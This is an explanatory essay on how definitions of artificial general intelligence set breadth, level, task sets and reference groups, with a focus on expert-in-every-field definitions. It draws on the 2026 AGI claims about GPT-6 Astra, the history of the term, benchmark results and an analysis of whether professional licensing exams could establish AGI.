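# What "general" means when artificial general intelligence is defined as expert-level performance in every field

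## Where the word "general" comes from and how AGI is defined today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with abilities about as general as a person's, unlike most software, which can do only one job. Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build it, but there is no agreed definition. One popular definition requires AI to perform like a human expert in every field. Others require only the abilities of an ordinary adult, or cover only paid work. How much "general" includes depends on which definition a speaker is using, and speakers often don't specify one.

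In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." His post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reprints in full, also mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way.

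Neither man said what he meant by AGI. The AGI Society, a research association, reviewed both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no particular definition, test or threshold in either. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, replied to Huang within hours that there was "no evidence and no definitions".

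Brockman was fairly open about the vagueness. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which implies that the threshold varies from person to person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call only weeks before, arguing that AGI was already here for certain tasks, which seems to contradict the word "general".

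### Language models and benchmarks

Astra is a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. Its developers start with a huge set of adjustable numbers, run the program over an enormous amount of writing, and adjust the numbers after each guess to make later guesses slightly better. To write an answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training rewards it for following instructions and solving problems correctly. The developers can also connect it to other software, and Brockman singled out its ability to use a computer to fill in forms, work through spreadsheets and move between web pages. People argue about whether Astra is general, which they did not do with chess computers, because the same program can draft a contract, explain a proof or translate a recipe.

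Most of the evidence in that argument comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people. The AGI Society lists several of Astra's results. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of routine tasks on a computer desktop. Using tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects.

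A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

A system can be called "human level" on a benchmark only after people have done the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, calls for testing a large sample of people under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and access to tools. It also calls for unpublished test questions, since a system trained on the answers may only be repeating them.

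Even a valid benchmark result covers only the tasks tested. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score shows that a system performs well on that benchmark, but cannot by itself show that the system has entered a different category of intelligence. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suggested that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

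### Older meanings of "general"

The idea that a mind differs from a machine in its range is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined a machine built to look and behave like a person and asked how anyone could tell the difference. He allowed that it might do some things as well as people do, or better, but argued that its failures at other things would show it was a machine. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought no machine could have enough parts to match the range of reason.

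Psychology gave the word a different sense. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, published a paper on "general intelligence" in 1904. He had noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a common factor, now known as *g*. Spearman's "general" refers to how scores correlate when many people take many tests. A person may score high on *g* and still lack a particular skill, such as cooking.

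The founders of AI again used "general" to mean reach. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a machine that manipulates symbols according to rules has all it needs for "general intelligent action." By that they meant the same scope of intelligence that people show. In any real situation, the system's behaviour suits its own ends and adapts to what the environment demands, within some limits of speed and complexity. Without the allowance for those limits, the definition would exclude people too.

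The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge." METR's *AGI*, an explainer from a group that evaluates AI systems, adds that Gubrud's definition required such systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. More recent retellings, including the one by Burnell and colleagues, omit "industrial or military", although the first definition was largely about replacing people in factories and armies.

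Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. The term that caught on came from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who suggested it in 2001 for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel was putting together. Kahn (2026) tells the story in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Goertzel and his collaborators wanted a name that would set their ambition apart from the AI of the day, now known as narrow AI, which could do only a single task once trained. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI" before taking Legg's suggestion.

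The book describes AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", as able to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and as able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Kahn fairly complains that nobody could say what a reasonable degree was or which problems counted. The definition is still informative because a system qualified by handling variety and by learning, without being compared with experts or with people at all.

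### Breadth and level

Since then, comparison with people has become the main way to define AGI, which adds a second quantity, level, to breadth. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level is how well it does them, usually compared with people. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models. A calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but can do almost nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its breadth is tiny. The first large language models were broad but had a low level. They would attempt a poem, a summary or a bit of history, but often did it badly.

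Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the word "general" was always about breadth. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was here. The argument is that although a language model, like a chess program, trains on one task, its task is predicting the next word of text, and text can be about anything. To predict it well, the model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, and users can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. Agüera y Arcas grants that people are built differently. Some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas a language model's linguistic abilities are not clearly separate from its other abilities.

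This is a reasonable reading of the history, but accepting an open-ended range of requests is not the same as having an open-ended range of abilities. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would accept any request, and nobody would call it general. We can measure breadth only after setting a minimum level at which a task counts as done, and the early language models look very broad or rather narrow depending on that minimum.

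Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first, and that it would have read far less than a person has and would learn and reason much better.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels on which a system must be both highly capable and highly general. The point on such a scale where the label "AGI" should begin is partly a matter of taste, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point."

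### Paid work and cognitive tasks

The best-known company definition is in OpenAI's Charter of 2018, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This defines breadth as a share of economically valuable work, and "most" means a system could qualify while still being unable to do a good deal of it. The level of performance is set by the people who now do the work, whoever they are. Johnson objects in Information Age that the measure depends on wages, regulation and what a society happens to reward, and that it favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. The measure also shifts when the economy changes. If a government started paying people to look after their elderly parents, there would be more economically valuable work, and every AI system would count as slightly less general even though the systems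 had not changed.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", where "generally" could mean "in most cases" or "across the board". Johnson replied by asking which humans these systems would be smarter than, and at what.

Some definitions use only a financial threshold and leave out tasks. According to press reports that Kahn cites, a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Oil companies have earned profits on that scale, so reaching the threshold is little evidence of generality. Huang first announced AGI in March 2026, in response to a test set by the podcaster Lex Fridman: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said yes, and noted that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he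 put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

A second group of definitions refers to cognitive tasks, which depend mainly on perceiving, remembering, reasoning or communicating rather than on strength or bodily skill. METR gives the common form, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks." Authors differ on which people the system should be compared with. Legg now asks only for "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", which he calls the natural minimum. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors chose "a well-educated adult" in a 2025 framework that Kahn describes. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. None of these standards requires expertise, so a system could meet any of them and still do a lawyer's work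 poorly.

### The expert in every field

Other definitions do require expert-level performance. METR surveyed the existing definitions and adopted a demanding one of its own, which requires AI to be able to take over the great bulk of non-physical work "at an expert level", including complicated projects that last for months.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive by 2029, goes further. In a 2025 interview, he said AGI can do "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time," according to TWiT's article *Beyond AGI*. He called this definition "pretty comprehensive", according to TWiT's transcript. He has worded it differently elsewhere. He told Science Friday that with AGI "a computer can do anything a human can do", and in an interview with *The Guardian*, excerpted by ZME Science, he described AGI as doing everything that any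 human can do, "but to a superior level." In the *Guardian* interview, he also allowed that for a few years after 2029, AI might still trail the top humans at things like writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

"All at the same time" is the demanding part. No human is an expert in every field, so Kurzweil is comparing one machine with many specialists. The phrase also rules out adding up the achievements of different machines. The AGI Society raises this point about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution within days of the September claims. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and check it, so the result is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

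Huang's name is attached to a version that runs through exams. Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia have defined AGI as a system that can pass professional certifications and standardized tests, across a range of professional fields, with top-tier scores. His recorded remarks are more tentative than that, and the bar in them moves:

- In November 2023 he spoke of software that takes "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and gets results "fairly competitive to a normal human", in a remark that Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* quotes. He expected this within five years.
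- At Stanford University in early 2024 the list grew to "every single test that you can possibly imagine", again within five years, according to iTnews Asia's *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*. AI could already pass legal bar exams, but it still struggled with specialized medical tests such as gastroenterology.
- Later that March, at Nvidia's own conference, the standard was a set of tests on which software does very well, or "maybe 8% better than most people." Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* names bar exams, pre-medical and economics tests, and the GMAT and SAT admission tests among the examples.

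Huang stated the definition conditionally each time. SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted his 2024 talk, reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024) that he was not sure whether passing every test would amount to a human kind of mind, and that for true AGI "you need to know what the definition of success is." So it would be unfair to say he claimed that exams settle whether a machine has general intelligence. He offered a target that engineers could check, and he picked exams because they come with a list of questions and a pass mark.

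Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets an even higher level. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. His examples are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.

When set that high, the definition of AGI comes close to an older definition of superintelligence, which was supposed to lie beyond AGI. In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's standard is still stricter, since it requires a wide margin over the best people alive. It also includes social skills, which the newer definitions tend to leave out. None of the exams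 in Huang's examples is designed to measure them, and Amodei does not include them among the fields he names.

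## Which tasks, which people and how many

Kurzweil's standard, an AI that can do what an expert in every field can do, is simple enough to write as a formula. Take a set of tasks *T* and a reference group *R*, the people who serve as the comparison. A system is an AGI if:

*score of the system on t* ≥ *score of R on t*, for every task *t* in *T*

Most definitions of AGI, except those based only on money, fit this pattern but fill it in differently. Someone has to choose the tasks in *T* and the people in *R*, and decide whether "every" means all of the tasks or nearly all. Someone also has to specify which tools are available, how much time and money the system may use, and how reliably it must succeed before it counts as able to do a task.

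The test conditions can change the result. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test only measures how well it searches. They also warn that a system can produce very different results when it repeats a complex task. The harness affects the cost of testing too. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best run on the puzzle games cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the one that preserved its reasoning.

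The definition also needs to specify carefully which people the AI is compared with. The paper behind DeepMind's levels of AGI, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (*Position*, 2023), gives the example of a self-driving car. The sensible comparison may be a driver with modern safety aids, because the car would replace that driver.

### What "every" can mean

No AI system could do literally "every task", because there are problems no computer program can solve, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes that anyone who defines AGI as the ability to solve any problem must be restricting the problems somehow, and that the definition's meaning then depends entirely on that restriction.

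Majumdar writes the claim that a system *A* is an AGI as AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), where *T* is the family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule and *B* is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. Majumdar argues that "*A* is an AGI" is undefined, rather than false, unless these are specified.

The frequencies matter because "every" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict, worst-case reading, the system must meet the threshold on each task in *T*, so adding a single task it does badly can disqualify it. Majumdar prefers a distributional reading, in which the system must succeed on a task drawn at random from the mix with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerable rate of failure.

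Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of writing tasks and 40% of tasks in unfamiliar software. In an office where 90% of tasks are writing and the rest are in unfamiliar software, it succeeds 93% of the time. In an office where the split is even, it succeeds about 70% of the time. If the pass mark is 90%, it counts as an AGI in the first office but not in the second.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict, which is too strong as a general claim. The proof mixes in a task that the system fails, and the theorem covers only changes larger than δ. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on 2%, a little over 3% of the mix would have to change to tasks it fails. Arbitrarily small changes can overturn the verdict only when the system is already at the pass mark, as with any pass-fail test.

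Another result in the paper is that no computable procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into AGIs and non-AGIs. This rules out a perfect universal test, but people can still gather good evidence about a particular system.

### Which people

Morris and colleagues handle the reference group by ranking systems against "skilled adults", meaning people who already have the relevant skill. They would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their scale has five levels above ordinary software:

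| Level | Minimum performance | Example that does only one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue |
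| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes |

A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues rate the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple code, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. A September 2025 revision of the paper still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved". Morris and colleagues think Competent best matches many existing definitions, including Legg's, and they place OpenAI's definition at Exceptional.

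Expert AGI is the level on this scale closest to Kurzweil's expert in every field, but "most" is much weaker than "every". Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%, and they decline to give a number. They also don't list the tasks, and they leave open whether some, such as learning, should be compulsory. They do say that a critic can show that a system hasn't reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This test is close to the strict reading of "every" and fits poorly with "most". The scale also divides performance much more finely than breadth, which has only two grades, narrow and general.

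Later definitions compare AI with one fixed group of people instead of a new group for each skill. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Bengio and their co-authors, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It describes one imaginary person and gives no percentile. Chemists and historians are both well educated, but neither could do the other's job.

Burnell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the levels paper, would instead test a sample of real people, all secondary-school graduates. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and work out what percentage of the sample a system beats on each. A system has a significant weakness if it falls below the median on even one faculty, and matches at least half of the sample if it is above the median on all ten. A system at the 99th percentile on all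 ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

These groups set very different standards for a task such as drafting a contract. If an AI is compared with skilled adults, it is compared with people who can draft contracts, most of them lawyers. The median person in a representative sample of adults has probably never drafted one, so a passable attempt would beat the median. At the strictest end, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, one of which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

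### The top tenth in ten fields

Requiring a high level in ten fields is much more demanding than requiring it in one. Suppose people count as experts in a field if they score at or above the 90th percentile of all adults, so that one adult in ten qualifies. If scores in different fields were unrelated, the share who qualified in all ten would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so the expected number who qualified would be less than one.

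In reality, scores in different subjects tend to rise together, as Spearman noticed. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that every pair of fields correlates at 0.5. Each score then behaves like the sum of two equally important parts, one shared across all ten fields and one specific to the field. People who are average on the shared part have about a 3.5% chance of reaching the top tenth in any one field, and practically no chance in all ten. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average on the shared part. Someone exactly at that level has an 88% chance in each field and a 29% chance in all ten. Across the whole population, about one person in 600 reaches the top tenth in all ten fields.

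| Required in each of ten fields | If the fields are unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Top tenth | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 |
| Top hundredth | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

"Almost all" is also a much easier standard to meet than "all". With the same correlation, requiring people to be in the top tenth in at least nine of ten fields, rather than all ten, roughly triples the share who qualify, to about one in 200. Requiring it in all of a hundred fields reduces the share to about one in 40,000.

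If the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list correlated with each other at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all of them. A sample of several thousand people would probably contain nobody at the 99th percentile on all ten.

So a demanding definition with ten broad fields does not exclude everyone if the comparison is with adults in general. But in practice nobody could qualify if the comparison is with skilled adults in every field, however strongly abilities in different fields are correlated. To rank in the top tenth of surgeons, patent lawyers and cellists, a person must first train as all three, and "every field" includes hundreds more.

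### The objection that people would fail

The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that a definition of AGI is fatally flawed if most people fail it. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition they fail must describe something else. The essay traces the mistake to the phrase "anything a human can do", which sounds like ordinary ability but includes whatever Einstein could do. Critics can then describe AGI as a human-level milestone and call it distant because AI falls short of a standard that almost no human meets. The essay would reserve "superintelligence" for systems that match the best people at everything.

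One commenter reversed the title's claim, arguing that a definition that *includes* most humans is the bad one, because most people can't do the interesting things humanity does. Another suggested comparing the system with the median person after a month of training in the task. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play a decent game in a month. This standard keeps the comparison with ordinary people without giving the system credit for beating someone who has never tried the task, though a month is far too short to learn surgery.

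In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd defends the comparison with skilled people on economic grounds. Employers hire people who specialize in a job, so an AI that only beats a randomly chosen person at it is not very interesting. An AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the workforce. It could also do AI research, which might speed up progress dramatically. Todd worries that announcing AGI early will make people think its consequences are mild. Morris and colleagues similarly associate their Expert AGI level with job losses and economic disruption, and think the most extreme risks are most likely at the two levels above it.

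This is a good answer to the objection, since a warning threshold need not be one that a person could pass. But if the threshold is meant to mark when AI transforms the economy, generality may be the wrong thing to measure. Todd acknowledges that an AI that was superb at scientific research and useless at most other jobs could still transform society. Generality may not be enough either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a general-purpose technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. The expert-in-every-field definition may therefore be a useful warning threshold, but that doesn't make it a good account of what "general" means.

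### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that sensible judgements are possible without one, because people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. They want to judge machines as people judge each other, by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving rather than from a single test.

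Erika Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence:

1. At the Turing-test tier, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. In a test at UC San Diego in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
2. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
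3. The superhuman tier calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the leading large language models (LLMs) had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because few people reach it. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability. They summarize their position as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." *R* in the formula is then a single person, so the ten-field problem no longer arises.

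They answer several objections by again comparing models with individual people. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. Models act only when prompted, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and accurate answers on request would still show intelligence. They also think intelligence doesn't require a body.

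Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, drew several replies from philosophers. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with the tasks that humans can do, but when some of those tasks turn out to need a body, they call that requirement biased towards humans. In the formula, this removes items from *T* partway through the argument. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the article, criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Will Conner found the Oracle example hasty. On a plausible view, a generally intelligent system must set new goals when its situation changes and carry knowledge from one domain to another, and an oracle that only answers questions need do neither.

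Tim Maudlin objected to relying on behaviour at all. In principle, a table that paired every possible typed input with a suitable reply could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When people infer intelligence from a conversation, they also rely on knowing that the speaker has a human brain. This objection is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence, but less of a problem for a definition of AGI based on what a system can do. Morris and colleagues deliberately consider only a system's capabilities, not how it produces them.

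People get credit for general intelligence on modest evidence because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with an olympiad medal, for example, can almost certainly count the chairs in a room. The same inference isn't justified for a model with a medal unless someone has shown that its abilities go together in the same way. A list of expert achievements is therefore weaker evidence of breadth for a model than for a person.

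In *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers know that a model produces its answers by statistically predicting text, and Vannacci argues that this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. Vannacci would accept that a system was AGI only if its behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. That condition looks too strong, since in principle a program's mechanism explains every step it takes. The same reasoning would also imply that people were not intelligent if neuroscience could fully explain their behaviour.

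In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to success on tests for which companies can train. They cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. This is their best evidence, because it shows how matching scores can hide a difference that would matter in use.

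Their treatment of mathematics is outdated. They discounted AI proofs of isolated open problems as quick recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of these problems remained open only because few people had tried them. Many people had tried the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI published an AI-generated proof in September 2026. Still, their main complaint is that AI is dependable in too narrow a range of situations, and a proof in one field, however hard, doesn't show that AI is dependable in others.

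### One model, several verdicts

When Brockman and Huang made their announcements, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design, a condition much like Vannacci's. Astra can reasonably be expected to do at least as well as the older models, but their results don't measure its performance.

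Many existing scores supply only the left-hand side of the formula. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The AGI Society gives no scores for human experts beside them. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception because people played the same games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Humanity's Last Exam allows a partial comparison. Specialists wrote the questions, so nearly every question presumably had at least one person who could answer it, while Astra, even with tools, got little more than half of them right. If *R* is the best person available for each question, Astra falls well short. If *R* is a typical expert in the field, the score doesn't show whether Astra matches *R*, since that expert might also get many of the questions wrong.

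The verdict on Astra depends on the definition:

| Definition | What it requires | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence comparable to an individual person's | Yes, as they said of weaker models |
| Forrester, "competent AGI" | Effective work in a specific domain under close supervision | Yes, at the lowest of four stages |
| Burnell and colleagues, median profile | Above the median adult on all ten faculties | Unknown, since good tests are missing for several faculties |
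| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Unknown, since the list of tasks does not exist |
| Expert in every field, strict reading | Expert level in each field, without exception | Not shown, and one clear failure would refute it |

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, sets the easiest standard here. It requires Astra to carry out connected tasks over several days and to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, but only within "a specific domain". That restriction is odd in a definition of *general* intelligence, and much of the definition would also fit a good specialized assistant.

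The strict reading, by contrast, makes AGI almost impossible to prove and very easy to disprove. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." If he is right, Astra is not AGI on the strict reading, though a handful of such failures would not disqualify it under a definition that requires only "most" tasks.

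Some tests name their tasks in advance, which leaves much less to argue about. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten varied tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus had earlier suggested five. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of those five might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing them all would show that it was. One of the five was to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, and Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence of that skill. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A language model would need a robot body to attempt this, and a definition limited to cognitive tasks excludes cooking from *T*.

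## What professional exams measure, in people and in AI systems

Most of the exams Huang mentions test whether somebody is ready to enter a profession or a university, which is a much lower standard than expertise. Professional exams still seem to avoid many of the disputes described above, because somebody has already chosen the tasks, set the pass mark and tested thousands of people. Governments trust the results enough to license lawyers and doctors partly based on them, and Huang's list of tests relies on that trust.

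### Expertise and minimum competence

An expert is reliably better at a job than most people who already do it, usually after years of practice. DeepMind's levels of AGI, for instance, place the expert at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. A licensing exam, by contrast, is meant to keep out people who aren't ready to begin.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. According to NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*, the bar exam exists to protect the public by helping to ensure that new lawyers have the "minimum knowledge and skills" for the typical activities of an entry-level lawyer. The last exam before an American medical licence similarly assesses whether candidates can apply the medical knowledge "essential for the unsupervised practice of medicine," according to its official description,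 USMLE's *Step 3*. The exam's cases are ones that a general, "as-yet undifferentiated" physician, who hasn't yet specialized, might see.

An AI system that passed every licensing exam would therefore resemble a qualified beginner in every field. That would be remarkable, but it would fall short of Kurzweil's standard.

Even a very high score on the bar exam doesn't show expert-level performance, because a percentile ranks a candidate against other candidates, nearly all of whom are beginners too. Candidates also have little professional reason to aim above the pass mark, as Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. Being in the top tenth of bar candidates is therefore a much weaker distinction than being in the top tenth of lawyers.

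### The argument from exams

Written out in full, the argument that exam results could establish AGI has three premises:

1. The exam in each field samples what work in that field requires.
2. Whoever passes the exam can do the work.
3. An AI system passes the exam in every field.

On this argument, the system can therefore do the work of every field, and so it is generally intelligent. Huang never claimed that much, but anyone who treats exams as the test of AGI needs a similar argument.

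The exam bodies work hard to make the first premise true. Before redesigning the bar exam, NCBE surveyed lawyers about what newly licensed lawyers do at work. It received nearly 15,000 valid responses, about a fifth of them from lawyers licensed for three years or less, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Bar examiners task force releases phase 2 report on national practice analysis* (2020). For Step 3, committees of academics, practising doctors and state licensing board members prepare the questions, and the content follows a model of general practice based on data.

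Even so, some of the people NCBE consulted doubted that the old bar exam measured minimum competence at all. *Building a Better Bar*, a study by the legal reform institute IAALS, divides minimum competence into twelve "building blocks", including dealing with clients, managing a workload responsibly, coping with stress and continuing to learn without a teacher. A written exam can hardly test these four. The study also concludes that multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to how lawyers think, though written performance tests resemble many of a new lawyer's tasks. Martínez adds that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles, which may differ from the law of the state where a lawyer practises.

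So the first premise is partly true. The exams test knowledge and written analysis fairly well, but they test most of the rest of the job badly or not at all. This is a problem when comparing people with language models, because a program trained on text should do best on the parts of a job that can be tested on paper.

### Validity

The second premise raises the question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. Validity depends on the conclusion as well as the test, so the same bar exam score can be good evidence that a law graduate is ready to practise but poor evidence that a chatbot is.

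Professional exams can leave out common sense and practical experience because examiners know that nearly every candidate has some. Most bar exam candidates have spent three years at law school, where teachers corrected their work. Doctors who take Step 3 have already examined patients under supervision. All of them have lived among other people for decades, so they know without being told that a frightened client may leave out the important part of the story. Bar examiners also check each applicant's character and fitness, which the American Bar Association's *Bar Exams* describes as a separate part of admission to the profession.

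Suppose that 90% of candidates who can do the work pass an exam, and so do 40% of those who can't.

| Candidates | Number who can do the work | Number who pass | Share of those passing who can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 law graduates | 80 | 80 | 90% |
| 100 AI systems | 10 | 45 | 20% |
| The same systems after practising on the exam questions | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The exam is the same in the first two rows, but the graduates start with an 80% chance of being competent and the AI systems with a 10% chance. In the third row, practice has raised the pass rate of the incompetent systems to 90%, matching that of the competent ones. The share of competent systems among those that pass is then 10%, the same as before the exam, so a pass provides no information about competence.

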